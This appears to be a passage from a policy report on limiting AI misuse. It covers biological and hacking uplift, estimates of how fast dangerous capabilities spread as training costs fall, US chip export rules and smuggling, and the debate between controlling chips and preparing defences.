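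Both results can be true if AI helps more with planning than with hands-on laboratory work, as we would expect if tacit knowledge matters. Neither result shows how much AI helps a real attacker. A plan that scores well may not work, and a trial in which so few people in either group finish can easily miss a modest benefit. The models tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones are much better at guiding someone through a long task.

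AI companies have been more worried than the laboratory trial alone would suggest. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* quotes a 2025 OpenAI document that described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This was OpenAI's judgement from its own tests, not a measurement of what novices managed to do.

### Hacking is a different case

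A hacker needs no laboratory and can retry within minutes of a failure. An AI model can also do the hacking itself, so the user needs much less skill than someone following its instructions by hand. *AI and Cheap Weapons* therefore treats hacking as limited almost entirely by expertise. It says the most exposed targets are old systems that people still depend on but rarely update, such as those in power plants and communication networks.

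Kapoor and Narayanan are less alarmed. For years, automated tools have been finding software flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download many of these tools. Defenders benefited most, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition was painful, as teenagers could take down major websites, and that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again.

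A large software company can use AI to find a flaw in its product, then fix it and send the fix to customers. A small hospital may be running a program whose maker has closed, and have nobody on staff who could install a fix even if one existed, so better tools will help the hospital only if somebody pays for the work.

The table sets out where each capability is likely to meet resistance once good AI models are cheap.

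| Capability | Scarcest input | What a good model adds | Main obstacles that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Fissile material and plant | Engineering advice | Enrichment, metalwork, the risk of discovery |
| Biological weapon | Expertise | Planning and advice | Materials, equipment, practical skill |
| Cyberattack | Access to a capable model | Most of the work | The target's defences, the model's safeguards |

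### Estimating the delay

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training the first model that has some dangerous ability, and the cost of training an equally good one then falls by the same factor every year. The time until a newcomer can afford it is:

t = log(C / B) / log(r)

C is the original cost, B is the newcomer's budget, and r is the factor by which the cost falls each year. For a newcomer with $1 million, the cost has to fall a thousandfold. That takes 6.3 years if it falls threefold a year and 3 years if it falls tenfold.

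| Newcomer's budget | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| $100,000 | 8.4 years | 4 years |

At the ninefold yearly fall calculated earlier from Epoch AI's figures, the time for the $1 million newcomer is 3.1 years, so the faster column is closer to recent experience.

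A steady yearly rate doesn't account for sudden jumps. A training method that is 30 times cheaper would immediately cut about three years from the slower estimate. The trend could also slow, since researchers have measured it for only a few years, and a capability that needs a very large model may have a minimum cost that better methods can't reduce.

The $1 billion covers one successful training run, and a newcomer may also have to pay for failed experiments, data and staff. These extra costs make the true delay longer, unless the methods leak or the company publishes them.

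The wait also depends heavily on the newcomer's budget. A small group might struggle to find $100,000, while a rich one like Aum Shinrikyo could spend far more than $1 million. With $100 million, the wait is only one or two years. Governments can often afford that much, so the estimate is almost no reason to feel safe from a hostile state.

Newcomers don't have to train a model to gain a dangerous capability. If the developer releases a model's parameters, or a thief publishes them, newcomers can download the model almost immediately. More often, another company trains a similar model and gives it away, usually within a year. The delay depends on the quickest route, which for most people is downloading.

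Companies may not keep giving away such expensive models, though. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the training cost of the latest open-weight models at more than $100 million and doubts that anyone would give away one that cost $10 billion. If $100 million were the most any company would spend on a model to give away, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would become freely available after one to two years, and one that costs $10 billion after two to four years. That is still much sooner than a small group could train its own.

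An attacker who has the model still has to complete other steps. These may take days for hacking, but for a biological weapon they could take years or never succeed. How soon harm could follow a model's release therefore depends on the type of attack.

### The American chip rules

The United States has tried hardest to control the chips. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later and partly relaxed them in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip, or chips no more powerful, to China. Officials now judge each application separately.

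An exporter has to meet many conditions. Sales to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers. For any given chip, the total computing power shipped to China can be at most half of what has been shipped to customers in the United States.

The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers and keep military users from reaching the chips over the internet. If it rents out computing power, it needs permission to give undisclosed users the parameters of models trained on the chips. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to check that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

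President Trump had announced the sales in December 2025 in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra (2026). The official explanation, however, was that controlled sales would strengthen American technology, as Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). As with the supercomputers of the 1990s, the commercial value of the Chinese market was an argument against a strict rule.

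### Smuggling

Some of the chips were reaching China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000. It then estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

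In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. In another, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing chips may not all have gone to China, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

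Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thinks investigators may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of it. Trade records offer a separate check. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggled chips could explain the $3.2 billion difference, although customs figures also differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

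The controls still have some effect despite smuggling on this scale. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, China has access to only about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, even counting smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Its own industry is far from filling the gap. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggled chips can also cost up to twice the normal price.

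The controls therefore seem to have made it harder for Chinese companies to build the largest AI systems. They do much less to stop a small group that needs only a few chips to run a model someone else has trained. If hundreds of thousands of chips can cross a guarded border, such a group could easily get eight. It might not need specialised chips at all. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* explains that powerful graphics cards for home computers can qualify for an exception to the rules because they are not meant for data centres.

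### Switching off a model

On 12 June 2026 the American government tried restricting the models themselves by ordering Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded by turning both off for all its customers, including Americans.

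The government lifted the restriction on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

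This control took effect much faster than any that governments have placed on chips or centrifuges. It worked because customers use these models over the internet and never hold a copy. Anthropic can block a suspicious user, add a safeguard or shut the whole service down in a day. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can do any of that, and users can remove its safeguards.

Nineteen days is also short compared with the time open-weight models take to catch up. Astral Codex Ten predicted that they would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 6 to 12 months if trends held. An order like this can allow time to fix a particular weakness, but the government would need China's help to stop Chinese companies from releasing similar models.

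### Are AI chips like uranium?

*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a plan, called Plan A, for the United States and China to jointly slow AI down. The aim is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, from about 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the plan would work. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed to it. Both governments would control who gets new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. They would then gradually raise the permitted level of AI together. After 2030 they would stop companies from training new open-weight models, but would make them publish their research so that other firms could build comparable models.

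The planners think the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. That seems optimistic when estimates of the number already smuggled into China differ more than fivefold. But the Chinese government would help look for them, and most AI chips sit in huge data centres that are hard to hide. The planners also calculate that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat.

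Critics of strict chip controls say that the comparison with uranium is a poor one. Uranium has only two important uses in large quantities, weapons and electricity, and inspectors can watch the power stations without learning anything about the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many ordinary uses, and nobody has a way to identify the dangerous calculations while keeping the others private. Whoever controlled the chips could also gain a great deal of power over everybody else.

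Plan A's defenders answer that the best AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone or laptop chips. The AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and only a few companies can design or make them. Astral Codex Ten compares the proposed rules to the rules for addictive medicines, which cover factories and pharmacies without turning the country into a police state. It also points out that the January export rules already require customer checks and laboratory tests. Those requirements apply only to sellers seeking a licence to export to China, while Plan A would cover every large buyer.

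Ordinary devices are a poor substitute for AI chips because they exchange data slowly and have little memory. Even with AI chips, the largest training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and no government could borrow that many in secret.

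This is reassuring about today's frontier, but less so about any fixed level of danger. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, the share of the world's devices needed would fall from 5–10% to about 1–2% after a year and 0.02–0.05% after three. If there are 8 billion devices, that is 2 to 4 million devices after three years and 50,000 to 100,000 after five. Newer devices would also be faster, so the number could fall more quickly.

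Plan A would try to slow this down, but its supporters accept that the deal could not last for ever. Once a university's computers could train a dangerous model, neither country could be sure that the other wasn't hiding computers that could do the same. They also see a problem if world production of consumer computing power roughly doubles, which they expect by the mid-2030s on current trends. Governments might then have to limit sales or require chips that can't train AI. Such chips would be awkward to design, because graphics and AI use much of the same arithmetic.

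Better algorithms could undermine the plan sooner. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers might find an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, and that governments should therefore restrict what researchers publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replied that such restrictions would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant thought most progress in algorithms depends on a lot of computing power. If that is right, controlling chips also slows progress in algorithms, which makes the critic's scenario less likely.

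As with the supercomputer controls, a limit on AI chips that rises every year can keep a rival behind the leaders, but preventing everyone from getting a particular capability requires a fixed limit, which would eventually cover ordinary computers.

### Preventing spread or preparing for it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes ways to keep dangerous AI permanently away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would control AI chips much as they control enriched uranium, with a licence for every sale and inspectors to check where the chips are. A chip could also work out its own location from signal delays and switch itself off if someone took it to a forbidden country.

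They would combine this with tighter security at AI companies and safeguards in the models. They don't expect to stop a superpower from stealing a model, because the necessary precautions would take years and drive away many of the Chinese researchers at American companies. They worry more that someone will publish a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction, because nobody could then take it back.

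Much of the case for controlling chips rests on the strong link between the computing power used to train a model and how well it performs. But this link holds only for models trained at around the same time, so a control that works at first gradually stops working as training methods improve.

Toner bases an objection on this. Policies aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few huge data centres, but helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, which becomes cheaper to reach every year. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough piece of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

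She would use the delay to prepare instead. She uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between when a model first has a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. During that time, power companies could improve their security and software firms could build the best models into their defensive tools. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and watch more closely for new diseases. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that limits on spread become less practical as more companies develop advanced AI.

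Companies can give defenders more time to prepare by holding back their models or by giving earlier warning. Suppose a developer predicts a dangerous ability six months before it releases a model, and an open-weight model matches that ability eight months after the release. Defenders have 14 months to prepare. They would have had eight if testing had revealed the ability only on the day of release.

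Fourteen months is plenty of time to fix a popular web browser, but probably not enough to replace old control systems in power stations or build new vaccine factories. Toner also admits that the buffer could vanish if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking, or if several dangers arrive at once.

Another danger is that nobody uses the buffer to prepare. Toner judged in 2025 that it had already begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens. Open-weight models with the same general ability as those she was writing about can probably already be downloaded. The defences she listed would still be useful, but much of the time to prepare has passed.

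Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect this work because it takes money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, whereas restricting a company may need only an order from the president. They worry that relying on restrictions will leave the world badly unprepared when a single technical advance makes them ineffective. But some attacks may stay much easier to carry out than to defend against, in which case even a well-used delay won't be enough.

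Toner supports limited restrictions to gain time, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. She objects to making them permanent because they would have to become more intrusive every year to have the same effect. How much time is needed depends on what else an attacker lacks. Even after everyone has a good AI adviser, governments can still guard fissile material and suppliers can still refuse suspicious orders for biological materials. Hacking requires no such material, so once a capable model is public, most protection has to come from fixing vulnerabilities in the targets.
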